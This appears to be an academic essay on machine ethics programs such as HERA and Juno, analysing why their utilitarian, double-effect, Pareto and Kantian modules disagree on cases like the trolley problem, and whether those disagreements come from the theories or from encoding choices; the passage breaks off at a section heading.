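# Interpreting disagreement among ethical theory modules in machine ethics reasoners

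## How one case is judged by several theory modules

Some machine ethics programs contain several ethical theories. The programmer writes each theory as a formula or a set of rules, called a theory module. The programmer then writes a single formal description of a case, called the scenario model, and runs every module on it. The result is a table with a row for each theory, a column for each option and a verdict in each cell.

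The modules often give different verdicts on the same case. Some of these differences are philosophical. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about some cases, and a program that encodes their theories well should reproduce that disagreement. Other differences come from the programmer, who makes many small choices when turning a theory into a formula and a story into a list of variables. Some of those choices change verdicts on their own.

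Three theories recur in these programs. Act utilitarianism permits an action when no available alternative has better consequences overall, regardless of the agent's means or aim. Programmers tend to take one principle from Immanuel Kant's ethics, the humanity formula of 1785, which forbids treating a person merely as a means. The principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, applies to actions with both a good and a bad effect. It allows harm as an unintended and proportionate side effect, but not as a means or an end.

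The modules need different information about a case. A utilitarian module needs numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. A double effect module also needs some way to weigh outcomes, as well as a description of what causes what and what the agent intends. A Kantian module needs a list of the people affected and, in some versions, whether each of them gains or loses.

### HERA

In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017), Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel presented a software library that runs several ethical theories on one scenario model. HERA, short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents, was first used in a talking robot called IMMANUEL. One of their reasons for using many theories was that an action permitted by several principles is more likely to be acceptable to more people. They also wanted to give different robots different moral personalities. They suggested that a robot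 whose principles conflict could signal uncertainty, hesitate, or ask a human what to do. These responses treat disagreement among modules as information about the case, so they work only if the disagreement doesn't come from a badly chosen equation.

The 2017 version of HERA had modules for utilitarianism, double effect, a do-no-harm rule and a Pareto principle (explained below). Bentzen and Lindner added Kant's humanity formula in 2018. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session*, a set of teaching slides, lists seven HERA modules, including the Kantian one, in Python and Prolog versions. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, counts this flexibility as HERA's advantage over other designs, but gives as a drawback that a human has to build the causal models in advance.

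### The causal agency model

HERA's scenario models have a fixed format, the causal agency model, which Lindner and colleagues adapted from the causal networks of Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern. Every variable in it is either true or false. The simplest example is the switch case, a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. The model has six components, written (A, C, F, I, u, W):

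- A holds the action variables: a1 for throwing the switch, a2 for refraining.
- W holds the options. Each option makes exactly one action true, so the bystander either throws the switch (a1 true, a2 false) or refrains (a1 false, a2 true).
- C holds the consequence variables: c1 for the death of the one, c2 for the death of the five.
- F holds the structural equations, one for each consequence. Here they are c1 := a1 and c2 := ¬a1, where ¬ means "not". The one dies exactly when the bystander throws the switch, and the five die exactly when the bystander does not.
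- u gives whole-number utilities to actions and consequences. The deaths get u(c1) = −1 and u(c2) = −5, and the survivals get u(¬c1) = +1 and u(¬c2) = +5. These are stipulated utilities: the modeller writes them in by hand.
- I lists what the agent intends with each action. For throwing the switch it is {a1, ¬c2}: to throw it, and to keep the five alive.

The equations must not be circular, so for any option one can compute the consequences that depend only on actions, then the ones that depend on those, and so on until every variable has a value. Throwing the switch makes c1 true and c2 false, and refraining does the reverse.

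So far, the model only gives what happens under each option. To find out what causes what, HERA uses interventions, which set a variable to a chosen value, ignore its equation, and recompute the rest. Lindner and colleagues call X a but-for cause of Y in a given option if both hold and Y would not hold if X were set to false. In symbols, M,w ⊨ X ∧ Y and M{¬X},w ⊨ ¬Y, where M is the model and w the option.

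When the switch is thrown, a1 (throwing the switch) and c1 (the one person's death) are both true. Setting a1 to false makes c1 false, because c1 := a1, so throwing the switch is a but-for cause of the death. It is also a but-for cause of the five surviving, because setting a1 to false makes c2 (their deaths) true. The one death, however, is not a cause of the rescue. If c1 is set to false while a1 stays true, c2 := ¬a1 still gives false and the five still live. HERA uses this test to distinguish a side effect from a means, so the death here counts as a side effect.

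Switching a1 off leaves a2 unchanged, so the intervention compares the bystander's act with a situation in which neither action takes place, which is not one of the options. This causes no problem in the switch case, because a2, the act of refraining, appears in no equation. It is left out deliberately so that the models can express the difference between causing harm and letting it happen. Lindner and Möllney state the convention in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* as "refraining never causes anything".

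### Three cases and their verdicts

Lindner and colleagues ran their modules on two further cases. In the boat case, an overloaded boat with four people in it is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea (a1), the boat stays afloat and the other three live. If they don't, all four drown. The possible consequences are that the boat sinks (c1), that the biggest person dies (c2) and that the other three die (c3). The equations are c1 := ¬a1, c2 := a1 ∨ c1 and c3 := c1, where ∨ means "or". The utilities again count deaths and survivals, with −1 and +1 for the biggest person and −3 and +3 for the others. The crew intend to save the three.

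In the lying case, a care robot has to get the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise and eat well. He is unmotivated, so the robot motivates him by falsely telling him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. The equations form a chain: the lie produces a false belief (c1 := a1), the belief produces motivation (c2 := c1), the motivation produces exercise (c3 := c2), and the exercise produces health (c4 := c3). The false belief has utility −1, health +5 and ill health −5. The robot intends only the lie and Mr. Smith's health.

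These are the published verdicts, with P for permissible, F for forbidden and N/A for not applicable.

| Module | Switch: throw | Switch: refrain | Boat: throw man | Boat: refrain | Lying: lie | Lying: refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | P | F | P | F | P | F |
| Double effect | P | N/A | P | N/A | F | N/A |
| Pareto | P | P | P | F | P | P |

The utilitarian module adds up the utilities of each option and permits the option with the highest total. In the switch case, the total is 4 for acting and −4 for refraining. The module permits acting and forbids refraining every time.

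The Pareto module permits any option that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it keeps all of the other's good consequences, adds no bad ones, and is better in at least one respect. In the switch case, each option leads to the death of someone who would survive under the other, so neither dominates and the module permits both. In the boat case, the biggest person dies either way. Throwing him overboard makes nobody worse off than refraining would, and it saves three people, so the module forbids refraining.

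The double effect module depends on the causal part of the model. In the lying case, setting the false belief to false removes the motivation, the exercise and the health benefit. The false belief is therefore a but-for cause of the good result, which makes it a harmful means, so the module forbids the lie. In the switch case, the one death is not a means to anything, so the module permits throwing the switch.

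In the boat case, the crew are permitted to throw a man into the sea to save the rest. This looks odd, but Lindner and colleagues anticipate the objection by pointing out that if a1 is set to false, the ship sinks and the man drowns anyway. Throwing him overboard is therefore not a but-for cause of his death.

The N/A cells for refraining could also read "permissible" or "forbidden" without a change in anybody's moral views. The table gives N/A because refraining has no direct consequences for the principle to assess, but the accompanying text calls refraining permissible in both the switch and the lying case. Under a literal application of the printed formula, the module would forbid refraining, because the formula requires the agent to intend some good consequence and refraining has no consequences to intend. Lindner and colleagues do not report this last result, which comes from working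 through their definitions by hand.

### Other programs, other tables

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes Juno, a close relative of HERA. Juno is an agent program that forms beliefs about its surroundings, builds a new HERA model from them at each step, and acts only on what the chosen module permits. According to the code history of MCAPL, a toolkit for verifying agent programs, Dennis was porting HERA's Python code to Java in March 2018. Juno is a reimplementation of HERA and now ships with MCAPL as its context-sensitive version. Matching verdicts from HERA and Juno only weakly confirm each other, because both programs work from the same definitions.

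Juno also shows how modules can disagree because their inputs differ. All its modules share one combined model, but each uses only the parts relevant to it. The utilitarian module uses the utilities. The Kantian module instead uses a list of the people whose interests count, a record of who is affected for better or worse by what, and a list of goals. If a modeller enters a benefit in one place and forgets it in the other, the two modules will work from different facts about the case, and a verdict table will present this as a disagreement about ethics.

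Dennis and colleagues tried Juno on a smart home that can switch on a games console to keep noisy children quiet. The utilitarian agent does so whenever a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. The Kantian agent does so only for the presents, because the children's quietness serves as the means, and they benefit from wrapped presents but not from a parent's television evening. This distinction is recognisably Kantian, but it depends on a single entry in the model, which Dennis and colleagues note in a footnote could be disputed. The "Kantian" behaviour also partly reflects utilitarian reasoning, because the Kantian module only vetoes options and the utilitarian module chooses among the rest.

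*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) uses a different technique, answer set programming, in which the programmer states logical rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. The framework has separate models of what happens, what causes what, the Good (which outcomes have value) and the Right (which actions are permissible). Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022) have since continued the work under the name ACE, for action, causality and ethics.

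The separation lets Berreby and colleagues change one part while keeping the others fixed. Their test case is a doctor with three experimental treatments, each given to 100 patients. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20. Beta cures 30 and kills 25. Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of the cured survive because they receive organs from the 30 who died. Berreby and colleagues first have the doctor value helpfulness, with cures counting for it and deaths against it. The net scores are −5, 5 and 20, so the act-utilitarian module permits only Gamma. They then replace helpfulness with respect for the right to life and leave the rules of the Right unchanged, and the same module permits only Alpha.

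The reversal follows from the published rules, which under the rights-based account count every patient the treatment does not kill as a good, including those it fails to help. The totals therefore become 60, 50 and 40. (Berreby and colleagues print only the verdicts; these totals are a hand calculation from their rules.) The swap also changes whether the theories agree. When the doctor values helpfulness, act utilitarianism permits only Gamma and double effect permits only Beta, so no treatment satisfies both. When the right to life replaces helpfulness, both theories permit Alpha. A row labelled "utilitarian" is therefore incomplete without an account of what counts as good.

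### Genuine disagreements and artifacts

A disagreement between modules is genuine if their verdicts differ because of what the theories claim. A difference or agreement in verdicts is an artifact if it comes from an encoding choice that the theory does not dictate.

The disagreement over the lying case in HERA's table may well be genuine. The robot's plan uses a harmful means, which double effect forbids but which is irrelevant under utilitarianism. If that description is right, including the claim that a false belief is a harm, the theories should disagree. In the boat case, the agreement between the theories may be an artifact. Utilitarianism and double effect both permit throwing the man overboard, but the double effect verdict relies on one particular definition of causation. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that Halpern has more elaborate definitions but do not use them.

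Two cells can differ because of the theories, their translation into formulas, or the encoding of the case. The translation is easy to underrate because each module is named after its theory, which makes the formula look official. Berreby and colleagues call their rules "just one of many possible translations". Their Kantian rule forbids any action that causes an event involving a person when that event is not the action's aim. Juno's Kantian rule forbids only using someone as a means to a goal that does not benefit them. An action that unintentionally harms a bystander, where the harm plays no part in the plan, therefore violates Berreby's rule but does not violate Juno's.

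Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, warn that computer scientists who do not consult a philosopher may implement a faulty interpretation of a theory. Their survey also suggests that it can be hard to tell which theory a program implements. Two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted the published systems by ethical theory, and after several rounds of discussion they still disagreed about four of the papers.

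The way a case is encoded can also change the verdict. Lindner and Möllney give a trolley example with one person on each track. HERA's deontological module (deontology judges actions by their own nature rather than their results) permits any action whose own utility is not negative. Pulling the lever has utility 0, so the module permits it, whereas in many textbooks deontology forbids it. The modeller can get the textbook verdict just by giving the pulling itself a negative utility. Lindner and Möllney think this is legitimate for someone who regards pulling the lever and causing the death as the same act. They conclude that moral judgment depends on both the principles and how one models the situation.

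The effects of translation and encoding are often hard to separate. *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, by Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, applies its own double-effect module to the switch case. Like HERA's, the module accepts throwing the switch, but it rejects doing nothing, which HERA's table marks N/A. Both programs use the same doctrine and story, so the difference cannot come from the theories. In HERA, refraining causes nothing, whereas Bonnemains and colleagues attach an event to it, the train hitting five people, and find the five deaths disproportionate to the one life saved. Their formula also weighs every fact in the resulting state of the world, while HERA's weighs only what the action causes. Either difference between the programs could explain the verdicts, and finding out which does would require changing each separately.

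Sometimes the encoding is plainly to blame for a module's verdict. *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a 2021 workshop talk by Dennis, presents a smart home that would not evacuate. People can leave only if they can see, and they can see only in daylight or with the lights on. Being safe is worth 10, having the lights on is worth −1, and being able to see is worth 2 or 0 depending on the context. The double-effect module permits an action only if its net balance is positive. Dennis's slides give the rules but no derivation, so the following calculation was done by hand. Suppose a fire breaks out in the dark, in a context where seeing is worth 0. Trying to evacuate has a balance of 0, because nobody can see the way out, and turning on the lights has a balance of −1. The module forbids both, so the house does nothing. Defenders of double effect would reject this result, which arises because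 the model gives the lights no credit for making an escape possible one step later.

That example is easy because the verdict is absurd. When each verdict in a table seems like one a philosopher might give, a reader needs to make several checks in a particular order. The first is whether the modules give the same kind of output, since "permitted", "required" and "best" are different kinds of verdict and a mismatch between them may not be a disagreement. The next checks concern single modules: whether a double-effect verdict stays the same when the causal equations are rewritten, whether the stipulated utilities decide the result, and which reading of Kant the formula follows. The treatment of refraining needs a separate check because it affects every module that uses causal information. The reader can then change the case one feature at a time to see what drives each verdict, and test the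 modules on cases whose answers nobody used to build them. A difference that remains after all these checks is a serious candidate for genuine disagreement, and only then does it make sense to treat it as a sign that the case is hard.

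## Putting permissions, obligations and rankings on a common footing

A P (permissible) in one row of a verdict table can mean much more than a P in another. When HERA's utilitarian module permits an option, it has compared that option with all the others and found none better. The double effect module runs five tests on each option without considering the alternatives. Juno's Kantian module only rules options out. When the children are quiet in the evening, it does not distinguish between the available actions, and Dennis and colleagues note that it is then as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. Evacuation is permissible here only in the sense that the module does not rule it out.

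### Permission sets

To compare such modules, a reader can reduce each row to a permission set, the set of options that the module permits in the case. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, describe moral theories in general this way, assigning to each choice situation the available options that a theory permits. If the set has one member, that option is obligatory. If it contains every option, the theory leaves the choice open. If it is empty, the theory forbids every available option, which Dietrich and List call a moral dilemma.

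HERA's utilitarian module always permits at least one option, because some option always has the highest total. It permits more than one only when options tie for first place, so its P nearly always means "obligatory". A double effect module can permit several options or none. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) gives an example where none is permitted, using the trolley case in which a bystander on a bridge can save five people by pushing a heavy man onto the track. The paper's double effect module rejects pushing him because the act is bad and his death is the means of rescue. It also rejects doing nothing, for the same reason as in the switch case.

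If the chosen module's set of permitted actions is empty, Juno defaults to doing nothing. An observer who sees the agent do nothing therefore can't tell whether the module permitted inaction or forbade everything.

A "not applicable" (N/A) cell contains no verdict, so it places the option neither inside nor outside the permission set. The same is true of "undetermined", which Bonnemains and colleagues allow as a third output alongside "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Their utilitarian module returns it when it cannot rank the outcomes, for instance when one decision saves lives, the other saves equipment, and the program has no way to compare the two.

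### The Pareto principle

HERA's Pareto module permits every option that no other option dominates. It uses only the sign of each utility. Lindner and colleagues count a consequence as good if its utility is positive and bad if its utility is negative. The module therefore cannot trade off one death against five, so it permits both options in the switch case.

The Pareto module must permit every option that the utilitarian module permits. Lindner and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from their definitions. Suppose x dominates y. Then x has all of y's good consequences and no bad ones that y lacks, and it also has at least one extra good consequence or lacks at least one of y's bad ones. Each such difference raises the total, so y cannot have the highest total and the utilitarian module does not permit it. The reverse does not hold, because refraining in the switch case is undominated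 although throwing the switch has the higher total.

The two modules can therefore differ without contradicting each other. When the Pareto module permits refraining, this means only that no alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. A utilitarian can accept that and still think refraining is wrong. The two would conflict only if someone proposed the Pareto principle as a complete account of right action.

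The proof also gives a quick test for errors. If a table has P in the utilitarian row and F in the Pareto row for the same option, either the two modules are using different utilities or one of them has a bug. There is no such test for double effect and utilitarianism, because double effect forbids the lie that utilitarianism permits and, in a case discussed below, permits an act that utilitarianism forbids.

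### Comparing the sets

The comparison then goes as follows.

1. Write down each module's permission set over the same list of options.
2. If a cell is N/A or undetermined, write the set twice, once with the option and once without.
3. Find the options that appear in every set.
4. Note whether the sets are identical, differ but share an option, or share nothing.

*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives a simple example of two views whose sets of permitted options differ but share an option. A diner must choose tofu over foie gras if animal suffering matters morally, but may eat either if it doesn't. The two views disagree about foie gras, but a diner who orders tofu complies with both.

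Applied to HERA's three cases, the procedure gives these sets.

| Case | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto | Shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | throw | throw (refrain N/A) | throw, refrain | throw |
| Boat | throw man | throw man (refrain N/A) | throw man | throw man |
| Lying | lie | none (refrain N/A) | lie, refrain | none |

All three modules permit throwing the switch and throwing the man overboard. Only the lying case has no option that all three permit. The last column is the same whether refraining counts as permitted or forbidden under double effect, so a reader who wants to know only what all three modules allow can check the status of refraining later. In the boat case, however, the reading of the N/A affects whether the sets of permitted options are identical or only overlap.

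When no option is common to all the permission sets, comparing the modules in pairs helps locate the conflict. In the lying case, the utilitarian and Pareto modules both permit the lie. If double effect permits refraining, it shares that option with the Pareto module, and the conflict to investigate is between utilitarianism and double effect, which have no option in common. With three or more options, every pair of modules can share an option even though no option is permitted by all of them, as with the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. An empty permission set has to be noted separately, because it rules out a shared option whatever the other modules permit.

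The treatment of undetermined verdicts can change whether the modules agree. Bonnemains and colleagues describe a military drone that can either block a missile threatening civilians and be destroyed, or carry on and destroy a launcher aimed at an ammunition factory. Their deontological module accepts both decisions. Their double effect module rejects blocking the missile, because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians, and it accepts or rejects carrying on depending on the rule for weighing several harms against several benefits. If the modeller ranks human lives above goods, the utilitarian module accepts only blocking the missile, and the three modules have no accepted decision in common under either weighing rule. Without that ranking, the utilitarian module returns "undetermined" for both decisions. All three modules then accept carrying on if "undetermined" is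 treated as permitted and the weighing rule allows the drone to carry on, but they have no accepted decision in common if "undetermined" is treated as forbidden. The comparison therefore stays open until somebody decides how lives compare with goods.

Dietrich and List point out that different moral theories can permit exactly the same acts for different reasons. In the boat case, the utilitarian module permits throwing the man overboard because total utility is higher, while the double effect module permits it partly because it doesn't count the throw as a cause of his death. A change to the causal equations could therefore overturn the double effect verdict without affecting the utilitarian one.

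### Cake or death

Lindner and colleagues also apply their modules to a robot that doesn't know what is good. In their example, which comes from Armstrong, the robot can either kill three people or bake them a cake. It is unsure whether deaths and cakes are good or bad, so it considers four models, in which the deaths have utility −3 or +3 and the cake has −1 or +1. The published verdicts give the following permission sets.

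| Model | Deaths | Cake | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto | Shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | −3 | −1 | bake | none | kill, bake | none |
| M2 | −3 | +1 | bake | bake | bake | bake |
| M3 | +3 | −1 | kill | kill | kill | kill |
| M4 | +3 | +1 | kill | kill, bake | kill, bake | kill |

In M1, where both outcomes are bad, the utilitarian module makes baking obligatory and the double effect module forbids it. The contradiction is less direct than it looks, because the utilitarian module permits baking only as the less bad of two options, whereas double effect requires an intended good consequence and a positive balance, which neither act in M1 has. The Pareto module permits both acts because each avoids the other's bad consequence.

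The M1 result also depends on the list of options, which doesn't include doing neither. Suppose the modeller adds that option, with no consequences and a utility of 0. By hand calculation from the published definitions, the utilitarian module would then permit only doing neither, because 0 is higher than −1 and −3. The Pareto module would do the same, since doing neither avoids a bad consequence and gives up nothing good. The double effect module would still forbid both killing and baking, though its verdict on doing neither depends on how the model represents refraining. All three modules would therefore forbid baking, which removes the contradiction over it without changing any theory or the utility of a cake. A module that compares options can reverse its verdict on an act when the list changes, whereas HERA's double effect module cannot if the rest of the model stays the same.

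#### Belief in permissibility

The robot starts by giving each model a probability of 0.25, then updates these probabilities as it observes people's reactions. Lindner and colleagues set the probability of observing praise for something at 0.8 if that thing is good and 0.2 otherwise. Likewise, the probability of observing a sanction for something is 0.8 if that thing is bad and 0.2 otherwise. After seeing somebody praise a cake, the robot assigns the models probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.40. After it also sees somebody sanction a death, it assigns them 0.16, 0.64, 0.04 and 0.16.

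Lindner and colleagues define belief in an act's permissibility under a given principle as the total probability of the models in which that principle permits the act.

| Module | Act | At the start | After praise for cake | After sanction for death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | bake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Utilitarian | kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Double effect | bake | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
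| Double effect | kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pareto | bake | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Pareto | kill | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The Pareto figures start at 0.75 before the robot has observed anything, because each act passes the Pareto test in three of the four models. The test is easier to pass, so the high starting figures don't indicate extra confidence about morality.

Learning that cake is good does not change the utilitarian module's figure for whether baking is permissible. Lindner and colleagues explain that the alternative to baking might be better, in which case a utilitarian would not permit baking. The same observation raises the double effect module's figure to 0.80, because that module doesn't compare an action with its alternatives.

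The utilitarian and double effect modules end with the same figures, 0.80 for baking and 0.20 for killing, but the utilitarian module reaches 0.80 by adding M1 and M2, while the double effect module adds M2 and M4. Splitting each module's final figures according to what else it permits shows the difference. The following numbers are a hand calculation from the published probabilities and verdicts.

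| Module | Only baking | Only killing | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Double effect | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Pareto | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0 |

For the utilitarian module, 0.80 is the probability that baking is obligatory. For double effect, that probability is only 0.64, with a further 0.16 probability that the robot is permitted to do either act. The double effect figures for baking and killing add up to 1 only because M1, which permits neither act, happens to have the same probability as M4, which permits both.

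Lindner and colleagues write that the three principles agree after both observations, and each does give baking the higher figure. But the probability that all three modules permit baking is 0.64, not the 0.80 or more that the summary figures might suggest, because they all permit it only in M2. This joint probability can't be found by intersecting the summary figures. It requires intersecting the permission sets within each model and then adding up the probabilities of the models in which all three permit baking.

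### What a ranking loses

The utilitarian module computes a total for every option, but the permission set keeps only the option with the highest total. In M1, where deaths are bad, the module forbids killing three people. In M4, it forbids baking a cake, which is good, because killing is stipulated to be better. Both options are marked F, even though the first is bad and the second is good. The set also doesn't record which option comes second. In Berreby and colleagues' example, act utilitarianism permits the doctor to use only one treatment. If that treatment ran out, the permission set wouldn't help the doctor choose between the other two. A reader who has the totals should keep them next to the sets.

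Some theories don't provide a ranking of options, so this loss can't always be avoided by giving every module a ranking. Dietrich and List use an example from Amartya Sen, in which politeness forbids a dinner guest to take the biggest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. Offered only the medium and the small piece, the guest must take the small one. If permissible pieces are the top-ranked ones, the first situation requires the medium and small pieces to be tied and the second requires the small piece to rank higher, so no single ranking of the pieces fits both. One could treat "medium piece when a bigger one is available" as a separate option, but Dietrich and List object that if every option includes its whole context, a ranking can represent any pattern of permissions.

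A ranking also can't reproduce double effect's empty set of permitted acts in M1, because any complete ranking of a finite list has something at the top. If a programmer scores both forbidden acts at −1, the module appears indifferent between killing three people and baking a cake.

### What a score invents

Some programs need scores because they combine several theories into one decision. The standard method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each theory assigns every option a number, and the program multiplies each number by the agent's credence in that theory (how confident the agent is that the theory is right). It then adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the highest sum. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, objects that many moral views don't supply such numbers. The Ten Commandments, for example, forbid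 coveting without assigning it a numerical value.

Even theories that assign numerical scores have no common unit. In Makins's example, a lottery winner has credence 0.4 in an impartial theory that scores a gift to a malaria charity at 1000 and a gift to family at 10. The winner has credence 0.6 in a family-oriented theory that scores the two gifts at 40 and 60. Weighted by credence, the charity gift scores 424 and the family gift 40. Multiplying the family-oriented theory's scores by 100 preserves its ranking and the relative sizes of its differences, but by hand calculation the family gift then scores 3604 and the charity gift 2800. Makins proposes asking how much the agent would desire each option if the theory were true. This yields usable numbers, but they come from the agent rather than the theory, so in a machine ethics program the modeller would have to supply them.

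Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let the weight of a theory vary with the context and the action. Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that may save many people, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. FROBO can save only the insulin or the patient. Its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin and its deontological rule favours the patient. The initial credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. But FROBO has little time or computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil reduce the weight of utilitarianism for the left room to 0.2 and raise that of deontology to 0.8. They keep the initial values for the right room.

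They then assume that the left room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while the right room scores 0 and 3. The left room's total is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 and the right room's is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient.

Giving less weight to a badly informed forecast is sensible, but it doesn't change the choice in this example. With the original credences for both rooms, the left room would get 0.6 and the right room would still get 1.2. The result depends on deontology's score of 3 for the right room, and the rule "fight fires in rooms where someone is in immediate danger" doesn't imply that number. If the score were 1, context would change the decision, because the original credences would favour the insulin by 0.6 to 0.4 and the adjusted ones would favour the patient by 0.4 to 0.2. These comparisons are hand calculations with Szabo and Modgil's formula.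 Szabo and Modgil leave open how a theory's scores should be assigned, and they accept that utility functions cannot properly represent deontological theories.

Weights that vary by action also make the result depend on each scale's zero point. Adding 3 to both of deontology's scores gives the left room 3 and the right room 6, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. With the original credences, the patient still wins by 2.4 to 1.8, but with the adjusted weights, the insulin wins by 2.6 to 2.4. A programmer who turns "forbidden" and "permitted" into numbers has to choose a zero point, because neither word implies one.

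Szabo and Modgil prove that their method can choose an option even when every theory prefers the same alternative. In a second version of FROBO's case, act utilitarianism scores the left and right rooms at 1 and 0, and a theory that combines rules with utilitarian calculation scores them at 4 and 3. Both prefer the left room. For that room, the theories' weights remain 0.6 and 0.4, which gives it 2.2. For the right room, the combined theory has a reliable rule, so its weight rises to about 0.87 and the room gets about 2.61. The right room wins because the theory with the higher scores has more weight there. Szabo and Modgil call this a violation of the weak Pareto principle, which concerns unanimity among theories and is different from HERA's test of dominance among consequences. They defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses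 in the total. If each theory permits only its top-ranked option, however, FROBO goes to a room that neither theory permits.

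## Checking a double-effect verdict against the causal model

Two modellers who agree on every fact of a case can still write different causal equations for it. The difference doesn't affect HERA's utilitarian and Pareto modules, but it can change a double effect verdict. An F in the double effect row may therefore come from the equations or from HERA's formula rather than from the doctrine.

### The doctrine and HERA's five conditions

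Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, describes the doctrine as the claim that people may sometimes knowingly cause what they may not aim at. In her terms, people directly intend their ends and the means they choose to reach them. Results they foresee but seek neither as ends nor as means are only obliquely intentional, a phrase she takes from Jeremy Bentham.

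Catholic writers broke the doctrine into four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two such lists, one from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* and one by Joseph Mangan (1949). Both require that the act itself is good or indifferent, that the agent does not will the bad effect, that the good effect does not come about through the bad one, and that the good is weighty enough to justify allowing the bad. HERA has five conditions because Lindner and colleagues split the requirement on intention into two:

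1. The act: its own utility is not negative.
2. No intended harm: nothing that the agent intends has negative utility.
3. An intended good: something that the agent intends has positive utility.
4. No harmful means: no consequence with negative utility is a but-for cause of a consequence with positive utility.
5. A positive balance: the utilities of everything the action causes add up to more than zero.

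The condition on the act matches the traditional one, except that a number set by the modeller replaces a judgment about what kind of act it is. The conditions on intention are narrower than Foot's account, because she counts chosen means as intended, while HERA's published models list only the act and the goal. In the lying case, the model lists the lie and Mr. Smith's health as intended, but not the false belief that connects them. This omission is harmless in that case because the ban on harmful means still covers the false belief.

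HERA's ban on harmful means is broader than the traditional one in two ways. The first is that it covers goods the agent never sought. Suppose that in the switch case the one person's death also frees a kidney for a patient the bystander has never heard of, and the modeller gives the transplant a utility of +1. The death is now a but-for cause of something good, so HERA forbids throwing the switch, according to a hand calculation from the published definitions. The traditional lists of conditions concern the good effect the agent is pursuing, and the bystander is not pursuing the transplant. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, presents a later version for planning systems that avoids this problem by checking only whether a harm is a means to one of the agent's goals.

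HERA's ban on causing harm as a means also covers harms of any size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the doctrine of double effect as concerned with grave harms such as killing, and says it is a misinterpretation to think that causing harm as a means is always wrong. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, but HERA forbids the operation if the modeller gives the lost limb a negative utility and makes the patient's survival depend on losing it.

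### When a harmless alternative exists

The positive balance in condition 5 does not account for the agent's other options. Suppose the bystander can also pull an emergency brake that stops the trolley before it reaches anyone. If pulling the brake is action a3, the equation for the five deaths becomes c2 := ¬a1 ∧ ¬a3, so the five die only if the bystander neither throws the switch nor pulls the brake. The results below are hand calculations from HERA's definitions.

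Throwing the switch still causes one death and saves five people, because the but-for test turns a1 off while leaving a3 off. The balance is −1 + 5 = 4. The death is still not a means to anything, so the double-effect module permits throwing the switch. It also permits the brake. The utilitarian module permits only the brake, which has a total of 6, compared with 4 for the switch. The Pareto module also permits only the brake, because it dominates both alternatives.

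The traditional doctrine forbids throwing the switch here because the agent could use the brake instead. This verdict doesn't come from proportionality as people usually understand it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as weighing the size of the benefit against the size of the harm, since five lives still outweigh one. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* puts the relevant requirement in its condition on intention, which says that an agent who could achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. Mangan doesn't list this requirement, but he does require a grave reason for allowing the harm, and it is hard to see what that reason would be when a brake is available. Aquinas does treat the matter as one of proportion. His example of self-defence out of proportion to its end is a man who uses more violence than he needs.

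On any of these readings, the module's P for throwing the switch is an artifact of HERA's formula. Readers can check other tables for the same artifact by looking for another option that achieves the same intended good with less harm. Requiring every option to pass the Pareto test as well would fix the brake example, but it wouldn't capture the stronger duty that the encyclopedia takes from Michael Walzer, who argues that agents must accept extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm they cause. The Pareto test would miss a less harmful option that requires such a sacrifice, because that option does not dominate the more harmful one.

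Other programs have the same gap. The planning version also requires only a positive balance, and its designers note that this does not demand the best outcome. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) requires the net benefit to exceed a chosen threshold, again without comparing options. Its informal list of conditions includes one that the agent would rather not have to act, so that the action is unavoidable. The program omits this condition because it requires difficult reasoning about what would happen in other situations.

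### Switch, loop and footbridge in two encodings

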